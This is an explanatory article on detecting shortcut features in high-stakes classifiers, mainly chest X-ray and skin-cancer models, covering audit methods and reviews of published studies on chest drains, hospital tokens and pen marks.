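# Detecting shortcut features in high-stakes classifiers before they cause harm

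## What a shortcut is and how an audit can find one

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, whether an applicant merits an interview, or whether a borrower will repay. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect past cases, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Then they measure its accuracy on cases they held back. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach its answers. If an incidental property of the cases correlates with the label, a model that relies on that property can score as well as one that relies on the illness or the skill, and the incidental property is often easier to learn.

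A cue is any identifiable property of an input, such as a pen mark on a skin photograph, the file format of a résumé, or the name of a college. A classifier relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. A shortcut is a cue that predicted the label in the training data and that the classifier relies on, even though it is not what the classifier should be judging.

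In the early 1900s, German audiences believed that a horse named Clever Hans could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements by the questioner. It answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) reproduced the effect in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, so it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape,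 location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source can't show which of these rules a network learned. Yet developers normally test on a random part of the data they collected, and a random split preserves every accidental link between cue and label.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that staff can see the most urgent new arrivals first. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the space around the lung, and the tube shows up plainly on the image. A few patients have drains for other reasons, such as fluid or recent surgery. The test data (all invented) look like this:

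| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model detects only drains, outputting 1 when it finds one and 0 otherwise. It is right about 80 + 882 = 962 patients, an accuracy of 96.2%, compared with 90% for declaring everybody healthy. Its AUC is 0.89. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. But the model misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, the only patients for whom an alarm would have changed anything.

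The numbers are made up, but *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging.

### Leakage, biased labels and proxies

Three neighbouring faults can produce similar symptoms, and each calls for a different repair.

Data leakage is a fault in the data or the evaluation, whereas a shortcut is a property of the trained model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found that it affected 294 papers across 17 fields. In one case, a model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included blood-pressure drugs. The chest drain is similar, since it is also a treatment that follows the diagnosis. A patient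 who has just arrived has no drain yet, so the test data contain information that the tool will lack when staff use it. A developer who lets images of the same patient into both the training and the test data has leakage whether or not the model relies on drains. And if a ward's portable scanner prints its name on every image, a model can rely on that name without using information from the future, because the name will still be there in daily use. The two categories overlap, though. Kapoor and Narayanan classify as leakage a pneumonia model that did badly at new hospitals, which Geirhos and colleagues present as a shortcut.

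A model trained on a biased label may predict its target well, but the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The developers had trained the program to predict health care costs, and because Black patients had poorer access to care, less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. Deleting a stray cue from the input would not fix this, because the problem is in the label. In the drain example, if the hospital took its labels from billing records for treatment, the 20 untreated patients would count as healthy. The drain detector's measured accuracy would rise to 98.2%, and no comparison against those labels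 could reveal the failure.

A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait such as race or sex. An input can be both a proxy and a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool whose model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges, even without applicants' names. Income in a credit model can carry information about race, which makes it a proxy and may create legal problems. But income can also bear directly on repayment, so it may or may not be a shortcut. If doctors at the invented hospital drained men's lungs sooner than women's, the drain would also carry some information about sex.

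### When the same cue is legitimate

Whether the drain is a shortcut depends on what the hospital uses the model for, even if the pixels and the correlation stay the same. The drain is a shortcut when the model sorts new arrivals. But if an administrator wants to search ten years of archived X-rays for patients treated for a collapsed lung, a visible drain is good evidence, and a model that ignored it would be worse.

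Researchers disagree about what disqualifies a cue. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified the reasons given in 287 papers. The most common, in 44% of them, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Irrelevance to the task appeared in 36%, social or ethical harm in 28%, and the objection that a human would not use the cue in 18%. Only 4% appealed to causation, which statisticians use to define a spurious correlation. These criteria can lead to different conclusions about the drain. If every hospital in the country drains 80% of its collapsed lungs before the X-ray, the correlation generalises perfectly, which would satisfy somebody who cares only about performance on new data but not somebody who cares about the 20 untreated patients.

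Patient traits are harder to judge. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that age and sex often have a real bearing on disease. Breast cancer, for example, is more common in women, and a model that ignored this could do worse. They therefore treat the use of such a trait as a shortcut only where it makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it overall, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. This rule is reasonable for age but works less well for the drain, which greatly improves performance on the hospital's own test data. An auditor needs a written statement of the model's intended use before testing starts, because the intended use cannot be worked out from the data.

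### Association, encoding and reliance

Auditors can run together three claims about a cue.

First, the cue is associated with the label. In the example, 82% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 2.2% of those without. This association existed at the hospital before anyone trained a model.

Another is that the cue can be read from the input. A second program could tell from the X-ray whether there is a drain. It might also be able to tell from the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer, in which case researchers say that the classifier encodes the cue.

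A shortcut feature causes harm when the classifier relies on it, and neither association nor encoding establishes reliance. For example, a perfect classifier that responds only to the lung would flag 82% of patients with drains and 2.2% of the others, because those are the proportions with collapsed lungs. Its scores would be closely associated with drains, but erasing every drain from the images would not change them.

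Brown and colleagues found that how strongly a model encodes patients' age can be a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. They trained models to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, then tried to predict patients' age from the models' internal numbers. The typical error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average, although the models had not been trained to represent age. The researchers then trained many versions that encoded age more or less strongly, on data in which age and illness were either balanced or tightly linked. Among versions that encoded age about equally well (errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on linked data. In a skin-disease model that encoded age strongly and performed unequally by age on acne, changing the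 strength of the encoding had no systematic effect on the inequality.

So finding that a model encodes a patient's age or sex justifies little more than a further test. The detection tools also need checking. When Cajas and colleagues ran a set of detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of the detectors reported one every time.

### Four tests on the same 1,000 patients

**Paired perturbation.** The auditor scores the same input with and without the cue and compares the two outputs. Some authors call this a counterfactual test. Here the auditor digitally erases the drain from 98 images and adds one to the other 902. Writing f(x) for the model's score on image x, the average change over n patients is

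average change = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ with drain) − f(xᵢ without drain) ]

The average is 1 for the drain detector, because every term is 1, and 0 for the classifier that responds only to the lung. The average can also be 0 when increases in some patients cancel decreases in others, so the auditor should report the share of decisions that flip too. The weak point of this test is the editing, because erasing a drain may leave a smear that the model responds to. The usual precaution is to make an edit of the same size somewhere harmless and check whether the score also changes.

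**Attribution.** An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of its input, for example as a heat map or a list of weighted features. An accurate heat map for the drain detector would highlight the tube, but an auditor might not notice. The drain lies where the air collects, so the auditor might mistake a blurry bright patch there for evidence that the model has found the collapsed lung. One advantage of attribution over paired perturbation is that nobody has to suspect drains beforehand.

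In a **subgroup test**, the auditor measures performance separately for cases with and without the cue. The detector finds none of the 20 collapsed lungs among the 902 patients without a drain, and it flags all 98 patients with one. Its AUC is 0.5 in each group, so the overall AUC of 0.89 came entirely from the difference between the groups. Accuracy would have been misleading here, because in the group without drains it is 882 out of 902, or 97.8%, which is higher than the detector's accuracy across all patients. Small subgroups also make estimates imprecise. If a better model had found 10 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 27% to 73%. A poor subgroup result also doesn't establish the cause, because untreated collapses may be smaller and harder for any model to detect.

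**Distribution-shift test.** The auditor measures performance on data where the link between cue and label differs from training. Suppose a second hospital X-rays people before treating them, so that only 10 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs have a drain, while 18 of the 900 other patients still do. The detector's accuracy falls to 89.2%, below the 90% it would get by predicting no collapsed lung for everyone, and its AUC falls to 0.54. The auditor now knows that something is wrong but not what, since the second hospital may also have different scanners and patients.

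External validation is a distribution-shift test on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. It exposes a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the disease doesn't hold at the new institution, so a good result doesn't prove that a model has learned the disease, though people often take it as proof. For example, the drain detector could be tested at a second hospital where doctors also drain 80% of collapsed lungs before the X-ray and 2% of other patients have drains. Although the patients, staff and machines are all new, accuracy is still 96.2% and AUC 0.89, and the detector again misses every untreated collapsed lung. An auditor can sometimes remove the link using data from the first hospital, by drawing a test set in which drains are equally common among patients with and without collapsed lungs. On a set of 20 collapsed lungs with a drain and 20 without,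 plus 18 other patients with a drain and 18 without, the detector's AUC is 0.5.

An outcome audit instead compares the decisions that different groups of people receive, without examining which cues caused them. In hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 draws scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Suppose the 98 patients with drains are 45 of 500 women and 53 of 500 men. The detector then flags 9.0% of women and 10.6% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.85. This passes the 0.8 threshold, but the ratio would be the same if the same flags had come from a sound reading of the lungs.

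### How many pairs an auditor needs

The drain detector changes its answer on every pair, so a handful would expose it. Real models mix many cues, and one cue may decide only a few cases. Suppose adding or removing a drain flips 2% of decisions. The chance of seeing no flip in n independent pairs is 0.98ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, that is, n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

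or 149 pairs. A cue that flips 0.5% of decisions needs 598, and one that flips 0.1% needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the flip rate gives nearly the same answers.

That is enough to catch a flip, but not to measure how often flips occur. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 pairs. If none of the 149 pairs flips, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. At a hospital that scores 50,000 X-rays a year, that would mean 1,000 altered decisions a year. The arithmetic also assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the cases the tool will be used on. If drains change the decision only on borderline images, even a very large sample of textbook cases will show no flips.

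### What each level of access allows

Which of these tests an auditor can run depends on what the developer or the buyer will hand over.

| Access | Tests it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box access): submit inputs, read outputs | Paired perturbation; attribution by masking parts of the input; subgroup and distribution-shift tests on the auditor's own labelled cases | Cues that nobody thought to vary |
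| Decisions with outcomes: a log of past scores and what happened to the people | Outcome audits; subgroup tests if the log records the cue; comparisons between sites | Reliance, since the auditor cannot change an input |
| Training data | Association between cue and label; checks for leakage and biased labels | Whether the model relies on the cue |
| Weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | Everything that queries allow, plus attribution from the model's internal workings and tests of encoding | Where in the data the shortcut came from |
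| Retraining: data, code and computing power | Altering the link between cue and label and comparing the resulting models, as Brown and colleagues did | The behaviour of the product itself, if the auditor can retrain only an imitation |

The kinds of access also differ in when they become available. A log of decisions with outcomes exists only after a tool has scored real people, and if staff acted on those scores, some of those people may already have been harmed. An auditor can get every other kind of access before the tool scores its first patient or applicant.

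*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that a meaningful audit must at least query the model, because models trained on the same data, or with the same procedure, can behave very differently, so only a test of the finished model gives evidence about that model. This is plainly right for the drain, since the table of 1,000 patients shows that a shortcut was available but not whether a given model used it.

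Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a finite number of queries cannot rule out a failure without further assumptions. They add that a developer who learns the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. They want auditors to have the weights, the training data and the documentation too. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes insufficient. For shortcuts, the practical difference is that queries can settle whether a model relies on a cue, such as chest drains, only once somebody has thought of that cue. An auditor with the training data can look for anything else that went along with the label, including things no radiologist would have listed.

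### How common such tests are

Much of this work began in medical imaging, where researchers still call a model's use of a shortcut a Clever Hans effect. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analyzed 37 of them closely. Some of the detection methods they found examine the model, some the data, and some the model's uncertainty and bias. They concluded that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

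## Chest X-ray classifiers tested on other hospitals and on untreated patients

Researchers who build chest X-ray classifiers rely heavily on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at one US hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software labeled the images for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and collapsed lung, by searching radiologists' written reports. In 2017 Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a neural network called CheXNet on this collection and described its pneumonia detection as "radiologist-level". They measured its performance on other images from the same hospital.

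### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network run by Indiana University. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each model's AUC for pneumonia on images not used to train it.

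| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own, and the joint model did significantly worse in Indiana. The single-hospital models' smaller drops in Indiana were not significant, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

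Zech and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. In roughly three-quarters of the positive-negative pairs behind the pooled AUC, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, so a model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.861, higher than either single-hospital model achieved on images from its own hospital.

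The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

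A model that a hospital trains only for its own use can also learn a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one department's images were archived with inverted colours.

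This shows only that the hospital could be identified from the image. To test whether pneumonia models rely on this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on both hospitals, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
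|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is much better evidence than the original drop. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the model did better on data from its training hospitals and the gap between those results and Indiana's widened. It is less clear how much the shortcut lowered performance in Indiana. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, again because there were so few cases. In the first experiment, the joint model had the largest gap of the three models but also the highest AUC in Indiana. Much of its gap came from an inflated score at its training hospitals, so a buyer who chose the model with the smallest gap would have chosen one that performed worse in Indiana.

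The hospitals also differed in ways unrelated to shortcuts. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The Mount Sinai labels counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. Without the engineered training sets, nobody could have told how much of the drop came from the shortcut rather than from differences in patients and definitions.

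### COVID-19 detectors built from unrelated collections

In 2020 many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few X-rays of patients with the disease were public, so groups commonly took positive images from GitHub-COVID and negative images from ChestX-ray14. Volunteers had assembled GitHub-COVID's 408 X-rays of 262 patients from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the ChestX-ray14 images came from a single hospital and dated from 1992 to 2015. A network could therefore predict the label from features that differed between the collections, such as cropping, lettering or the patient's posture.

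DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Researchers were publishing directions for making their models instead of the trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the team built and tested hundreds of variants of a representative model. Their results are strong evidence about the approach, but not about any particular published detector.

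The researchers tested the models on external X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. The models did very well on held-out images from their own sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. (If performance means AUC above the 0.5 of guessing, a perfect model that lost half would fall to 0.75.) The researchers then trained models on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images came from one region and were published by one research team. Those models also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on the other dataset.

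DeGrave and colleagues did more than most to rule out other explanations for the gap. They tried simpler networks, in case a large network was more prone to learning accidental patterns, and they tried training on a single diagnosis instead of 15. They also considered that doctors may publish the clearest cases, so that the images from papers would show more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labeled from laboratory tests. To test this, they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. None of these changes closed the gap.

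The researchers still had to find out which cues the models relied on. Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. A second network, which redrew negative images to look positive, frequently altered the markers too. The researchers tested these possible cues by editing images. In one published example, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative image's score by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's score by as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied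 the odds by about 700. The researchers used the models' internals for the heat maps, but the external test and the edited images needed only black-box access.

DeGrave and Janizek proposed to Physics World that every participating institution contribute both positive and negative images. Later work supports their view that the source of the images matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 collections for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. Both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists had put together, but neither did in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

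### When a shortcut works at the new hospital too

A model can also do well on an external test by using shortcuts that are present in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, and these networks worked on both datasets. If more men than women test positive in two cities, a COVID-19 detector that relies on sex and was trained in one city will keep part of its advantage in the other. Patient positioning, which the edited images had shown that the models relied on, also carried over. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The direction of that conclusion is sound, but "a minority" is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the half that survived external testing depended on such cues.

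Zech and colleagues had raised the same worry about chest drains and about portable scanners, which go to sicker patients everywhere.

A bad external result can also be misleading. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The first set ended in February 2021 and the second in January 2022. The drop alone doesn't show whether the cause was a shortcut or a change in the disease, its treatment or the people getting X-rays. Performance can also rise at a new site. Zech and colleagues point out that a model with noisy labels at its original hospital may do better on external images that a physician has selected as clear examples, which could mask a loss from a shortcut.

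An auditor can remove some of this ambiguity by controlling the test set. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, uses the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. A gap between groups then can't be due to one group having more of the difficult diagnoses. The same method works for hospitals if the auditor has recorded the differences that matter.

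### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The example of the invented hospital with the drain detector resembles a real case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied a copy of CheXNet that Zech had made public. A radiologist reviewed its errors on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the missed cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

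The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure, but 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated, so the overall AUC mostly measured how well the model found patients who were no longer in much danger.

The researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case and the average conceals how the model does on each. It can occur without a shortcut. In the same paper, they examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, and the difficulty of seeing subtle fractures is enough to explain that gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not add or erase drains in the X-rays, so their numbers alone can't rule out that the pneumothorax gap also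 arose because some cases are harder to see.

In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax models gave consistently higher scores to images with a drain, both among patients with pneumothorax and among those without it. The size of the collapse can't explain higher scores in people who have no collapse. However, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues warn in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021) that a drained patient with a negative label may still have some trapped air that nobody can see on the X-ray, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

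Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the subgroup test with new models and a second public collection, CheXpert. CheXpert had no drain labels, so two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognize drains and found 300 pneumothorax images with one. Each test set contained 300 patients with pneumothorax and 300 without, and the sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax patients who had drains. The AUCs below are for models trained on 24,000 CheXpert images.

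| Positive cases in the test set | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images only slightly reduced the difference between drained and undrained cases, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on ChestX-ray14.

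The table also shows how a shortcut can survive external validation. The models had a higher AUC on patients with drains at an external hospital (0.811) than on patients without drains at the hospital where they were trained (0.767). If 80% of the external pneumothorax patients had drains, the share Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in ChestX-ray14, the external AUC would be about 0.78. That figure would hide the AUC of 0.655 for the external patients without drains, who still needed a diagnosis.

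None of the 300 negative images had a drain, so this design could not measure false alarms in patients with drains. Rueckel and colleagues included patients with chest tubes in both the positive and negative groups. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a university hospital in Munich, 760 of them with pneumothorax, and recorded whether each patient had a chest tube. Tubes were present in 75% of the patients with pneumothorax on one side and 13% of those without pneumothorax. The researchers, some of whom worked for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, tested CheXNet and three of the company's prototypes.

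One prototype, trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUC of 0.601 for pneumothorax without a tube and 0.767 with one. Its AUC rose to 0.856 when only the positive cases had tubes, but it could not tell positive from negative cases when only the negative cases had them. This last comparison is the hardest test of a tube shortcut, and it is relevant to intensive care units, which contain both patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. An audit that splits only the positive cases by whether they have a tube omits this test.

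The final prototype did much better, with AUCs of 0.831 without a tube and 0.892 with one. People had outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in every positive training image. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that such outlines could also suppress shortcuts that nobody has identified, because they direct the training towards the disease. This is plausible, but the final prototype was also trained on images from many more hospitals, including the test hospital (3.4% of its training data), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlines. Some bias towards tubes remained, especially for the smallest collapses.

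### Finding subgroups that nobody recorded

Hospital databases record age and sex, so auditors can easily compare those groups, but somebody had to suspect that drains mattered and label them by hand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. In the first, an expert lists subgroups in advance and labels the test data, which works only for subgroups the expert thinks of. In the second, an expert studies the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, which can reveal unexpected subgroups but may miss rare ones. In the third, a program searches for subgroups first. The researchers used the numbers that the network computes just before its answer to sort the pneumothorax cases into clusters, then picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so anyone who looked at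 images from both would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

The same program failed on a collection of bone X-rays. The model did especially well on images showing metal hardware, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.91 overall, but the program's clusters barely separated these images, with hardware appearing in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training pushes a network to discard variation that doesn't help it predict the label, so the numbers inside the network may no longer reflect the property an auditor is looking for. A strong shortcut should be easier to find from these numbers than a fault in image quality, because the shortcut helps the network predict the label.

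### Commercial products

Most of the models above were research models, and the rest were company prototypes. Few published tests of commercial products report results separately for patients with and without a chest drain, although comparisons of overall accuracy are more common. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner et al., 2023) compared four products with radiologists on X-rays from 2,040 patients. The products were Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgences, ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion, according to the medical news site Healio (2023). In late 2025 a British group tested nine pneumothorax tools on 394 X-rays. All nine had the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, reports that their overall accuracy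 ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% and that they found between 54.3% and 92.5% of pneumothoraces.

A tool could reach even the best of those overall rates while relying heavily on a shortcut. If 80% of the positive patients had drains and the tool identified all of those patients, it could reach 92.5% overall while finding only 62.5% of the untreated collapses.

Two studies of Annalise products concern related cues. In 2022 Hillis and colleagues tested a tool that moves suspected pneumothorax up the reading list. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, the tool correctly cleared fewer than 80% of patients without pneumothorax in some groups with associated findings, such as rib fractures, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery. The researchers, who disclosed the vendor's involvement, suspected that the tool was treating these findings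 as evidence of pneumothorax, even in patients whose pneumothorax had resolved. They added that a human reader might do the same. That would be reasonable for a rib fracture in somebody who has just had an accident, but signs of past surgery are more like a chest drain, since both are traces of treatment.

Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested Annalise CXR on 2,568 X-ray studies and found that it detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters with AUCs above 0.99. Several of the researchers worked for the company. The paper cites the chest-drain problem as the classic example of hidden stratification, but the subgroups it examined were types of tube. The result makes it likely that the product can also recognise a chest drain, but does not show whether a drain changes the pneumothorax score.

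A test from Japan does address chest drains. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) evaluated Fujifilm's CXR-AID on emergency and intensive care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. They identified pneumothoraces from CT scans taken within six hours of each X-ray, which avoids the unreliable labels of the public collections. Counting each side of the chest separately gave 114 sides with pneumothorax and 340 without. The software found 34 of the 50 pneumothoraces with a chest drain (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%), a difference that was not significant.

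This is encouraging for CXR-AID, and a gap as large as the drain detector's would have been obvious. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points better for patients without tubes to about 20 points better for patients with them. The interval would be wider still if it allowed for patients who appear more than once. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take about 350 pneumothoraces in each group.

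Differences in pneumothorax size could also hide an effect of the tubes. The software found 97% of large pneumothoraces and 45% of small ones, and a working tube makes a pneumothorax smaller. If the drained cases were harder to see and the software still found them as often, the tubes may have helped it detect them. The researchers did not compare cases of equal size with and without tubes. They also did not report how often patients without pneumothorax had tubes, so the study does not show whether the software fails on such patients, as the Siemens prototype did. Skin folds caused ten of the 19 false alarms, and external medical devices caused two.

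The hospital had been using CXR-AID on patients since April 2023, when the study's images begin. The comparison needed only archived X-rays, matching CT scans and the ability to run CXR-AID, so a hospital with a similar archive could do the same comparison before buying the software.

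## Skin-cancer classifiers tested by altering the image

The chest-drain studies compared different patients, so they could not fully separate the effect of a drain from that of the size of the collapse. Separating such effects is easier with skin, because a researcher can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again, keeping the patient and the mole the same.

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, altered images to test a classifier for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. The classifier was already approved as a medical device in Europe. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen before removing it, so a classifier trained on clinic photographs could learn to associate the ink with cancer. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas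 and 107 harmless moles) with and without pen marks, using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows the deeper layers of the skin. They ran the classifier on these pictures, then cropped out the marks and ran it again.

| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (sensitivity) | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pen marks | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With pen marks | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
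| Marks cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The marks also pushed the one melanoma the classifier had missed without them over the threshold. This suggests that the classifier may miss a melanoma because nobody has marked it yet, though one case is too few to tell how often that happens.

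The cropping result is harder to interpret. Specificity rose well above the 84.1% for the original unmarked pictures, so removing the ink can't fully explain the increase. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change may have helped. Cropping the unmarked pictures in the same way would have separated the effect of these changes from that of removing the ink.

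### Why the same mole has to appear twice

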